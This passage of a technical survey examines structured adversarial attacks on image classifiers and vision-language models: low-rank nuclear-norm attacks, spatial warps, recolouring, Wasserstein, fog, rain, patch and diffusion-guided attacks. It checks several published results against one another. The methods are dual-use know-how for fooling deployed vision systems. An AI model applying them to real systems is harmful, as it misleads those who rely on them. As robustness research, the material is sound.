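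The changes are also simple partly because of the algorithm. *Frank-Wolfe is Approximate Broximal Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example in which the Frank-Wolfe step has rank one, but the best linear step within a short l_2 distance of the starting point uses every singular vector pair of the gradient. Two attackers with the same nuclear-norm budget can therefore produce quite different patterns.

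The step size depends on an estimate of how quickly the gradient changes, which is the only quantity the attacker has to tune. The loop does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so the attacker clips the image to that range at the end. Clipping can push the change slightly outside the nuclear ball.

### Confining the change to a region

A rank-one pattern usually covers the whole image. In one CIFAR-10 test, the nuclear attack altered an average of 1,022 of the 1,024 pixels. For an attacker who wants to blur only the dog and not the grass, Kazemi and colleagues divide the pixels into groups, for example along the outlines of objects, and add up the nuclear norms of the groups:

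$$\|\delta\|_{\mathcal{G}} = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} w_g \,\|\delta[g]\|_*,$$

where $\delta[g]$ is the part of the change that falls in group $g$ and $w_g$ is a positive weight. The rest of the loop stays the same. The linear step now puts its whole budget into a single group, as a rank-one pattern of size $\rho/w_g$, and leaves the other groups at zero. A low weight permits a larger change, so the attacker can give low weights to busy regions, where people are less likely to notice a change.

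The published rule for picking the group appears to be wrong. It selects the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm (after dividing by the weight), but the gain from a step depends only on the largest singular value. If the gradient has singular values of 4 and 0 in one group and 3 and 3 in another, and the weights are equal, the rule selects the second group and gains $3\rho$, although the first would gain $4\rho$. The norm given in the appendix of the 2020 preprint implies the correct choice. An attack that follows the printed rule stays within its budget but may be weaker than necessary.

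Kazemi and colleagues tested the group version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 trained on l_2 attacks. At a radius of 1, it altered an average of 148 pixels in the images that fooled the model, and the model's accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 32.6% under the whole-image version. At a radius of 3, the group version altered an average of 225 pixels, and accuracy was 34.6%.

They conclude that the group version alters fewer pixels than rival sparse attacks, but their figures don't fully support this. On MNIST, the rival Coordinate Search altered 32 pixels and left accuracy at 90.7%, while the group attack at radius 1 altered 55 and left it at 97%. On CIFAR-10, the rivals' largest change to a pixel value is listed as averaging more than 2, although the scale allows no change above 1, so those runs probably used different units or went wrong. Other researchers nonetheless used the method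 as a baseline in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025), which looks for one change that disrupts an object detector throughout a video.

### ME-Net and the motive for the attack

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) based their defence, *ME-Net*, on the fact that photographs are close to low-rank. They found that for the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five singular values capture 90% of the image's energy (the sum of the squared singular values). If most of a picture lies in a few simple patterns, one can delete many of its pixels and recover them from the rest.

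ME-Net does this to every image before classifying it. It places the three colour channels side by side to form a matrix of 32 × 96 numbers and sets a random selection of pixels to zero, keeping about half of them in one version. Then it looks for the matrix $M$ that solves

$$\min_M \|M\|_* \quad \text{such that } M_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ at every surviving pixel},$$

where $X$ is the image that came in. The solution is the simplest picture, in the nuclear sense, that agrees with the remaining pixels. The network learns from ten rebuilt versions of each training image, with different masks. Yang and colleagues hoped that masking would destroy the carefully arranged adversarial noise and that the rebuilding would restore the main shapes in the picture.

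Because the rebuilding step is not differentiable, the attack on ME-Net used BPDA, which runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient through a differentiable approximation of it. After 1,000 steps with an l_infinity budget of 8/255, ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three earlier defences that clean up the image kept 9% or less under attacks of this type. Combined with adversarial training, ME-Net reached 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

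Kazemi and colleagues suspected that the defence worked only because ordinary noise is not low-rank. If so, the rebuilding step should preserve low-rank noise along with the picture. Yang and colleagues had tried one low-rank attack of their own, which left accuracy at 64.9%, doing less damage than their standard attack.

Later work casts some doubt on the idea that ME-Net simply separates low-rank pictures from full-rank noise. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) found that ordinary PGD noise often affects only part of an image's range of singular values, and described it as approximately low-rank. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) likewise reports that adversarial noise lies mostly in a few dominant directions.

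### What the attack did to defended networks

Kazemi and colleagues tested each of three CIFAR-10 networks with two defences, adversarial training on l_infinity attacks (following Mądry and colleagues) and ME-Net without adversarial training. Every attack ran for 20 steps, and the PGD attack had the usual l_infinity budget of 8/255.

| Network | Defence | Unaltered images | Nuclear, radius 1 | Nuclear, radius 3 | PGD |
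|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | l_infinity training | 81.25% | 44.28% | 3.06% | 49.95% |
| ResNet-18 | ME-Net | 93.45% | 29.66% | 4.01% | 4.99% |
| WideResNet | l_infinity training | 85.10% | 43.16% | 2.82% | 52.49% |
| WideResNet | ME-Net | 95.27% | 40.09% | 16.04% | 12.73% |
| ResNet-50 | l_infinity training | 87.03% | 40.97% | 2.64% | 53.01% |
| ResNet-50 | ME-Net | 92.09% | 47.66% | 17.81% | 9.14% |

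The ME-Net results do not support the suspicion that prompted the attack. On ResNet-18, ordinary PGD reduces accuracy to 4.99%, and the nuclear attack does slightly more damage only at a radius of 3. On the two larger networks, PGD does more damage than the nuclear attack at either radius. An evaluator who ran only PGD would have rejected all three ME-Net classifiers, so the low-rank attack did not expose a weakness that PGD had missed.

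These PGD figures are also far below the original ones. Yang and colleagues measured between 33.2% and 52.6% for ME-Net with 20 attack steps, depending on how many pixels the masks kept. Kazemi and colleagues report using the same training settings, so the difference is unexplained. Because ME-Net had already failed against ordinary noise in their tests, it is a poor choice for testing whether low-rank noise has a special effect.

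By contrast, the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18 keeps 49.95% accuracy under PGD but only 3.06% under the nuclear attack at radius 3, and the other two l_infinity-trained networks show the same pattern. Kazemi and colleagues then attacked a network made more robust by adversarial weight perturbation, a refinement of adversarial training that also disturbs the network's parameters. It kept 53.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 36.46% under the nuclear attack at radius 1 and 1.68% at radius 3.

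On ImageNet, they attacked an l_infinity-trained ResNet-50 using 1,000 images, 66.66% of which it classified correctly before the attack. The nuclear attack reduced accuracy to 51.58% at radius 1, 24.90% at radius 3 and 11.01% at radius 5. AutoAttack with an l_infinity budget of 8/255 reduced it to 25.19%, almost the same as the nuclear attack at radius 3. (The text puts the nuclear result 23% lower, which does not match the table.) But the average l_2 norm of the successful changes was 3.62 for the nuclear attack and 11.76 for AutoAttack, and the nuclear attack's images were also closer to the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity. This is the paper's best evidence that low-rank changes can reduce accuracy a lot for their size.

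The attack depends heavily on access to the network. Changes that Kazemi and colleagues made for one undefended ImageNet network fooled a different one at most 18% of the time. Training on nuclear attacks made a network more robust to them but less robust to l_infinity attacks. Against nuclear attacks with a radius of 1.5, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 28.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.14% for the l_infinity-trained one. Under AutoAttack with an l_infinity budget of 4/255, it kept 50.1%, while the l_infinity-trained network kept 65.12%.

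### How large the changes really were

A nuclear norm radius of 1 and an l_infinity budget of 8/255 are not directly comparable, so interpreting these scores requires comparing the size of the changes by a common measure. The checks below are not in the paper, but they apply simple arithmetic to its published figures.

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and its l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The nuclear norm is therefore never smaller than the l_2 norm, as *Frank-Wolfe is Approximate Broximal Gradient Descent* also notes. Yet for the network with adversarial weight perturbation, Kazemi and colleagues list an average l_2 norm of 1.49 and an average nuclear norm of 1.00, a pair of values that no single matrix can have.

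The likely explanation is that each colour channel had its own ball of radius 1 and that the listed nuclear norm is the average over the three channels. Savostianova and colleagues define the nuclear norm of an image as this average. Each channel can then have an l_2 norm of up to 1, and the whole image up to √3, about 1.73, so 1.49 is possible. The MNIST figures also fit, because MNIST images have only one channel and their listed nuclear norm is always larger than their l_2 norm.

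Another clue comes from the single-step attack in the 2020 preprint, which moves nearly every pixel value by 8/255. A 32 × 32 matrix of entries ±8/255 with random signs has a nuclear norm of about 4.8. Kazemi and colleagues list 4.04 for the attack, which is plausible as an average over three channels but much too small to be a sum.

On this interpretation, a "radius of 1" allows an l_2 change more than three times as large as the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A radius of 3 allows a change of up to 5.2, and the average change at that radius was 3.54 for the network with adversarial weight perturbation, so the drop to 1.68% accuracy occurred at about seven times the usual budget.

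The same figures confirm that the attack works as its designers intended. The rank of a matrix is at least the square of the ratio of its nuclear norm to its l_2 norm. For PGD noise on the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18, the nuclear norm averaged 3.88 and the l_2 norm averaged 1.68, or about 0.97 per channel if the channels contribute equally. The ratio is 4, so a typical channel has a rank of at least about 16 out of 32. For the nuclear attack at radius 1, the same calculation gives 1.3. The nuclear changes are much closer to a single pattern than PGD noise is, though PGD noise may be simpler than random noise.

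#### Comparing attacks of equal size

A fair comparison sets the low-rank attack against attacks that can use the same l_2 distance in any pattern. Kazemi and colleagues ran such attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on l_2 attacks. The nuclear attack at radius 1 left 33.31% accuracy, and AutoAttack with an l_2 budget of 1.0 left 33.37%. But the nuclear attack made larger changes to get that result, so it is weaker for a given l_2 distance. In a smaller test on the same kind of network, its successful changes at radius 1 had an average l_2 norm of 1.64. AutoAttack with a budget of 1.5, still below that average, left only 9.57% accuracy.

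AutoAttack is both a stronger optimiser and less restricted, which explains part of the difference. But ordinary PGD with 20 steps and an l_2 budget of 1.5 left 18.86% accuracy, so the low-rank attack was also weaker than PGD for its perturbation size.

The paper has one table, about adversarial training, that compares the nuclear attack with an l_2 attack on an l_infinity-trained network, a ResNet-18. AutoAttack with an l_2 budget of 1.0 reduced accuracy to 27.36%, while the nuclear attack at radius 1 reduced it only to 38.04%, even though its changes were probably larger. Their average l_2 norm was about 1.4 in the preprint. Much of this network's weakness to the nuclear attack may therefore be the weakness to l_2 changes that Tramèr and Boneh had already found in l_infinity-trained networks.

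#### Averages over different images

Correcting another mismatch favours the nuclear attack. For the network with adversarial weight perturbation, Kazemi and colleagues list an average l_2 norm of only 0.54 for AutoAttack at 8/255. An attack that uses this full budget on a CIFAR-10 image has an l_2 norm of about 1.7, and elsewhere the paper gives an average of 1.69 for images that AutoAttack fooled.

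The figure of 0.54 is consistent with an average that counts every image AutoAttack failed to fool as zero. AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 85.57% to 53.90%, so it fooled 31.67% of the images, and 31.67% of 1.69 is 0.54. The same calculation reproduces the figures of 0.11 for a budget of 4/255 and 0.61 for a second network at 8/255.

The nuclear figure cannot be an average of this kind. At radius 1, the attack fooled about 49% of the images, and even if each of those changes had the largest possible l_2 norm, 1.73, the average would be only 0.85, not 1.49. The table therefore compares an average over all images with one that includes many zeros, which makes AutoAttack's changes look much smaller than they were. On the images it fooled, AutoAttack's changes had an l_2 norm of about 1.69. The nuclear attack, with an average of 1.49, reduced accuracy to 36.46%, compared with 53.90% for AutoAttack.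 It therefore beat AutoAttack's l_infinity version at a similar l_2 size, although AutoAttack's l_2 version might have done better still.

#### Results that should not be possible

Kazemi and colleagues also attacked classifiers protected by randomized smoothing. For a ResNet-18, they list a certified accuracy of 52.26% at an l_2 radius of 0.25 and an accuracy of 48.66% under a nuclear attack with the same radius. If the nuclear radius limited the change to the whole image, the change would have an l_2 norm of at most 0.25, and accuracy could not fall below the certified 52.26%, apart from rare sampling errors.

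They present this as the attack bringing accuracy down to the certified level, but a mismatch of units or procedure is more likely. With a separate ball for each colour channel, a radius of 0.25 permits a total l_2 norm of up to 0.43, and the certificate for 0.25 does not cover changes that large. The two measurements may also have used different images or counted the smoothed classifier's abstentions differently. A single misprint is an unlikely cause, because accuracy under attack is below the certified figure in four of the nine comparisons.

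On ImageNet, the accuracy of an l_2-trained ResNet-50 under the nuclear attack is 60.91% at radius 0.5, 54.24% at radius 1.0 and 57.9% at radius 1.5. Accuracy shouldn't rise at the largest radius, because that ball contains the other two and the best attack within it must do at least as much damage. A misprint is a better explanation for the rise than a real effect. If the last two figures were swapped, the correct sequence falls steadily and nearly matches the l_2 PGD results beside it (61.01%, 57.99% and 54.97%). If they weren't, the attack failed to find stronger perturbations in the largest ball, and its scores overstate the network's robustness.

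### Whether the low rank matters

Savostianova and colleagues later ran the comparison at equal size on other networks. Their attack represents the change to each channel as the product of two thin matrices, which caps its rank, and updates both matrices by gradient steps. They tested it on eight adversarially trained networks, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

When the low-rank changes had the same l_2 norm as ordinary PGD's, they did less damage on all eight networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, accuracy was 85.0% under PGD and 88.6% under changes with a tenth of the full rank. When the low-rank changes had the same nuclear norm as PGD's, they did more damage, and accuracy fell to 71.8%. On an ImageNet network, accuracy was 39.9% under PGD, compared with 45.5% under the low-rank attack at equal l_2 norm and 23.7% at equal nuclear norm.

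The reversal follows from the definitions. At equal l_2 norm, the low-rank attacker chooses from a subset of PGD's options, so it should not be expected to do better. At equal nuclear norm, a low-rank change can have a much larger l_2 norm, which helps the attacker. Which attack counts as stronger therefore depends on which norm better describes the changes an attacker can make without being detected. Kazemi and colleagues argue for the nuclear norm because its changes look natural or go unnoticed. They judged by eye that changes of radius 1 on CIFAR-10 and radius 10 on ImageNet were imperceptible.

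The paper's experiments give good evidence that l_infinity-trained networks fail under smooth, low-rank changes that exceed the l_infinity budget. The evidence that the low rank itself causes the failure is much weaker. The paper includes no plain l_2 attack of the same size for the network with adversarial weight perturbation or for the l_infinity-trained ImageNet network. It does include a plain l_2 attack on the ResNet-18, and that attack did more damage than the low-rank one with a smaller change.

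## Attacks that warp, recolour, cover or regenerate an image

PGD and the nuclear-norm attack both add numbers to an image's pixels. Most other structured attacks pass the image through a transformation, such as a rotation, a colour shift or a layer of simulated fog, and the attacker controls only its settings. Let $A(x, d)$ be the image that the transformation makes from $x$ with the settings $d$, and let $D$ contain the settings that the budget allows. The attacker then has to solve

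$$\max_{d \in D} L(\theta, A(x, d), y).$$

*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) writes warping attacks in this form and notes that other transformations would also fit it. An l_p attack is the special case where $A(x, d) = x + d$ and $D$ is an l_p ball.

If $A$ is differentiable, the attacker can still use gradients, because the chain rule turns the gradient for the pixels into a gradient for the settings. Suppose the only setting is a brightness added to all four pixels of a patch, and the loss gradients for those pixels are 3, 0, 4 and 5. The gradient for the brightness is their sum, 12, so the attacker brightens the patch. If the gradients were 3, −4, −5 and 6, they would sum to zero and a small change in brightness would barely affect the loss, although PGD could still raise it by changing each pixel separately. A transformation therefore gives the attacker less freedom than an l_p ball,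 but it can change the pixels by much more.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker three settings: an angle $\theta$ of up to 30° in either direction, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

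$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

A 30° rotation moves the pixel at (10, 0), measured from the centre, to (8.66, 5). That point lies between the pixels of the new image, so the program blends neighbouring values. It fills any space the rotation leaves empty with black.

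An attacker who can only rotate and shift an image has three settings to choose, the angle and the shift along each axis, and can try nearly every combination. Engstrom and colleagues tested 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 versions of each image, and counted an image as fooled if any version fooled the network. They compared this grid search with 200 steps of gradient search, the worst of ten random attempts, and a single random attempt. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

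| Network | Unaltered | One random | Worst of ten | Gradient | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 33.24% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, l_infinity training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |

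Adversarial training on l_infinity attacks barely helps on CIFAR-10 and hurts on MNIST. When the attacker could only shift the digits, the MNIST network trained this way kept 34.13% accuracy, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary one.

Gradient search did worse than ten random guesses on all four networks. An evaluator who relied on it would have reported more than five times the accuracy that the l_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network kept under the grid search. The gradient search used nearly as much computation as the grid search. Each of its 200 steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 600 forward passes, compared with 775 for the grid.

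Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift to find out why. The plots show many peaks, most of them low, and a search that only climbs stops at the nearest one. The MNIST plots also have large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. PGD also finds many peaks in an l_p ball, but Mądry and colleagues found that those peaks reach similar heights. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of settings causes this difference. With thousands of pixel values to change, some direction usually leads upwards, but with only three settings there may be none.

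*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and shifts. It also reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly, so a coarser grid probably comes close to the worst case.

Rotating and shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, which could cause errors by itself. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the entire picture visible. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on bordered images still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%, so cropping does not explain the failure.

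Networks can learn to resist this attack. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised accuracy under the grid to 69.17% on CIFAR-10. Slightly widening the training range and taking a vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image raised accuracy to 82%.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the attacker six settings instead of three, adding scaling and cropping, and limits their joint norm to $\epsilon$. This limit is exact but harder to picture than "30° and 3 pixels". If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, a shift setting of 0.1 moves every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 1.6 pixels. A scaling setting of 0.1 moves pixels at the edge by the same distance but does not move those at the centre.

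### Smooth warps

A warp can move each part of an image differently. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a flow field, which gives every pixel of the new image a displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$. The displacement determines where in the original the pixel gets its value, and if that position falls between pixels, the neighbouring values are blended. For example, if the displacement is a quarter of a pixel to the right, and the original has the value 100 at that pixel and 180 at its right-hand neighbour, the new value is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 180 = 120. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 displacements, or 2,048 numbers, which is far too many for a grid search, but the attacker can follow gradients instead because the blending is differentiable.

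Xiao and colleagues set no hard limit on the warp. They minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{\left(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)}\right)^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the flow field. The first term measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen class is below the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once the chosen class wins. The second term compares the displacement of each pixel $p$ with those of its neighbours $q$, so it penalises flows that tear the image apart. The weight $\tau$, usually 0.05, balances the two terms. The attack minimises this loss with L-BFGS, a gradient method that uses recent steps to estimate how the loss curves.

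The penalty limits only uneven movement. If every pixel moves ten places to the left, neighbouring pixels have the same displacement and the penalty is zero. An evaluator therefore cannot infer the maximum displacement from $\tau$, and two images attacked with the same $\tau$ may have changed by very different amounts.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255, the warps succeeded 49.19% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a one-step gradient attack on the pixels and 21.4% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower pixel attack based on optimisation. On a wider network, the warps succeeded 31.6% of the time and the pixel attacks 14.9% and 13.9%. (The paper's text puts the pixel attacks below 10% throughout, which does not match its table.) These figures show that l_infinity training leaves a network open to warps, but because only the pixel attacks had a perturbation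 budget, they do not show that a warp does more damage than pixel noise of a comparable size.

To check whether the warps were hard to notice, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers pairs of images, the original and its warped version, for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped image in 47.01% of trials, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. The images were 299 × 299 pixel photographs, warped to fool an undefended network. The study did not test warps made to fool adversarially trained networks, which may need to be larger.

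Xiao and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This restored the correct label for 45% to 50% of the warped CIFAR-10 images. When they attacked the network with the averaging built in, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version, the Elastic attack, which has an exact budget. The attacker chooses a displacement of at most $\epsilon$ in either direction for each pixel, and the program then smooths these displacements with a Gaussian blur. Because smoothing takes an average, no displacement can exceed $\epsilon$ afterwards either.

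### Colour maps

A colour attack leaves every object in place. ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), recolours the whole image with a single function that maps each old colour to a new one. If the function makes a certain red slightly lighter, it lightens every pixel of that red, whether on a car or a sign. An l_infinity attacker, by contrast, could lighten the same red on the car and darken it on the sign.

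The attacker sets the function's value at the points of a coarse three-dimensional grid of colours, and the program interpolates between them. Each colour may move only a fixed distance along each colour axis, which gives an exact budget, and a smoothness penalty like Xiao and colleagues' keeps similar colours similar. The budget also depends on how the program represents colour. In one of the paper's examples, the attack left conspicuous bright green patches when it used ordinary red, green and blue values, but the result was more realistic with CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people.

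*ColorFool* (2019) describes an attack that splits an image into regions and recolours them at random, without using gradients. It relies on prior knowledge of which colours look natural where, so it can turn a wall green but not a person's skin. The paper reports high success rates against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The attack is limited by a set of rules about plausible colours, which can't be summarised in a single number.

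Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, compare two later colour attacks, cAdv and NCF, with PGD on defended networks. They apparently made the images on an undefended network, Inception-v3, and then tried them on adversarially trained networks. Against one of these, PGD succeeded 30.8% of the time, cAdv 38.7% and NCF 42.5%. Against a second, the rates were 19.0%, 26.2% and 27.8%. The colour attacks' advantage is consistent but modest, and both networks date from the early years of adversarial training, when developers trained on weaker, single-step attacks.

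### Moving brightness between pixels

Suppose an image has three pixels in a row and only the first is lit: (1, 0, 0). Moving the light one pixel gives (0, 1, 0), and moving it two pixels gives (0, 0, 1). Both altered images are at an l_2 distance of √2 from the original. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of brightness moved by how far it moves, so it is 1 for the first altered image and 2 for the second. Changing (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) moves a tenth of the light by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

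For larger images there are many ways to move the light, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest. If $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them, then

$$W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij},$$

where the amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in $x$, and those arriving at each pixel to its value in $x'$. Small shifts, rotations and stretches all have a low cost. The total brightness has to stay the same, so an attacker cannot simply lighten the picture.

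Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) built the first attack based on this distance in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They ran PGD with a Wasserstein ball in place of the l_p ball. The projection is difficult because finding the nearest image in the ball also requires finding the best way to move the light. They approximated it with a modified version of the Sinkhorn iteration, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of $\Pi$ until they have the required sums. They let light travel only within a 5 × 5 window, which reduces a plan for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image from more than a million entries to about 25,600.

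With a radius of 0.1, enough to move a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel, the attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. Adversarial training on the same attack raised it to 76%, but that figure depends on the attack, which later work found inadequate.

### Compression, weather and texture

Some attackers change a description of the image that a program then turns back into pixels. The JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues uses the description stored in JPEG files, which represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. The attacker runs PGD on the weights, with a limit on the change in each one. Raising the weight of the flat pattern by 16 brightens all 64 pixels in the block by 2 levels. JPEG rounds the weights, which would stop gradients from passing through, so Kang and colleagues replace the rounding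 with a differentiable approximation.

Their other new attacks take over the random choices of programs that draw weather or texture:

- *Fog* comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which draws a cloudy pattern by filling in the points between those it already has. Each new point is the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink as the detail becomes finer. The attacker chooses the offsets.
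- *Snow* consists of flakes in random places, and the attacker sets their brightness and direction.
- *Gabor noise* is a texture of many small striped blobs, for which the attacker adjusts properties such as the orientation and width of the stripes.

A distortion size $\epsilon$ limits the settings of each of these attacks, so the budget is exact in terms of the program, but how much of the picture fog or snow hides at a given $\epsilon$ depends on how the program draws it. In Kang and colleagues' examples, random versions of the attacks rarely affected the classifier, while optimised versions produced confident errors. The optimised snow was lighter than the random snow it started from. Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave limited protection. It raised the average score over five structured attacks and an $\ell_1$ attack from 14.0 to at most 42.3, where 100 roughly means doing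 as well as networks trained on those attacks themselves.

Weather attacks have since spread to other kinds of images and models. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, cover satellite pictures with fog that they draw from Perlin noise, a standard method in computer graphics for making clouds and smoke. They add up six layers of noise, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before, and adjust the resulting mask by gradient steps. The program then mixes the fog layer $F$ into the picture:

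$$x' = \lambda F + (1 - \lambda)\, x.$$

The weight $\lambda$, which the paper presents as a control on strength, is also an exact budget. Both images have values between 0 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than $\lambda$. A weight of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 levels out of 255, compared with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8. On one satellite image dataset, 83.74% of the attacks also fooled networks that the attacker had not used to make them. The fog's large, smooth shapes may help the attacks transfer, because different networks rely on many of the same coarse features.

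Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, attack vision-language models, which match pictures to descriptions, by adding rain and several soft light sources that brighten parts of the scene. The attacker can adjust the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the drops, and the position, strength and reach of each light. The attacker first finds how strongly to mix a fixed layer of rain into the picture, and then tunes the drops and lights together.

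Gradients are unreliable for this kind of drawing, so the second stage uses CMA-ES. This method samples a group of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the best ones before sampling again. Groups of 15 worked about as well as larger ones.

The attack reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, on 300 photographs:

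| Model | Unaltered | Lighting attack | Rain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 54% |

The lighting attack is an earlier method that changes only the illumination. Hu and colleagues also tested the rain images, without re-optimising them, on models that answer questions about pictures. The accuracy of one of these models, LLaVA-1.5, fell from 68% to 38%.

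Several penalties discourage heavy distortion, but the attack has no overall budget, and its limits are loose. The first stage may give the rain layer a weight of 0.7, which leaves 30% of the original picture. In the second stage, the published lighting formula halves the brightness of any pixel that no light source reaches, although a penalty on the average brightness works against this. Hu and colleagues did not include equally heavy rain with random settings in their comparison of attacks, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the optimisation and how much from bad weather. The four models had no adversarial training, so the experiments did not test l_p defences.

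### Changes to small regions

A change can also be structured in where it falls. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, slide a window across the image to divide the pixels into groups, and search for a change that uses few of them. To the usual terms for fooling the network and keeping the change small, they add the penalty

$$\tau \sum_{g} \|\delta[g]\|_2,$$

which has the same form as Kazemi and colleagues' group norm, with l_2 norms in place of nuclear norms. Suppose the whole change has an l_2 norm of 2. If it lies in one group, the sum is 2. If it is spread evenly over four separate groups, each part has a norm of 1 and the sum is 4. Concentrating the change is cheaper, and many groups end up with no change at all.

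Xu and colleagues solve the problem with ADMM, which splits it into simpler pieces, solves each in turn and makes the answers agree. The method enforces a cap on the change to any single pixel value exactly, but it does not fix the number of groups in advance. An evaluator can use the result to map the regions where small changes affect the classifier most.

A printed patch has the simplest budget of all, the area it covers. If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

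$$A(x, d) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot d,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. Inside the patch, the attacker may choose any colours. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it contains 75 numbers. If each changes by half the full range, the l_2 distance is about 4.3, more than eight times the usual budget.

An attacker who puts a patch on a real object can't set exact pixel values in the camera's image, because distance, angle and light vary. Attackers usually handle this by simulating many views during the search and maximising the average loss over them. Kang and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind, which put patches on stop signs and altered eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. They note that such attacks require someone to make the object and apply only to particular types of image. But patches are among the few structured attacks that someone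 can carry out without access to the digital image.

### Images from a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. An attacker can steer this process so that the finished picture looks natural to people but fools a classifier. In Huang and Tang's attack, the model takes an ordinary step towards a picture of the true class, and the attacker then adds a small push towards the class that the classifier should choose:

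$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p\left(y_{\text{tar}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1}\right).$$

Here $\bar{x}_{t-1}$ is the partly cleaned picture after the ordinary step, $p(y_{\text{tar}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1})$ is the probability the classifier gives the wrong class, and $\sigma_t^2$ shrinks the push as the noise disappears. After a full pass of 1,000 steps, the attacker adjusts the starting noise and repeats the process, three times in all.

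The attacker may not start from a particular photograph, so there may be no original to measure a distance from. The guidance scale $s$, which Huang and Tang set to 0.3, controls the strength of the attack but does not limit how different the picture may become. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, use the same kind of scale for images from laser scanners on cars. Their attacker starts pushing only after the model has settled the layout of the scene, and every push is exactly $s$ long, but later denoising steps can still enlarge or undo it.

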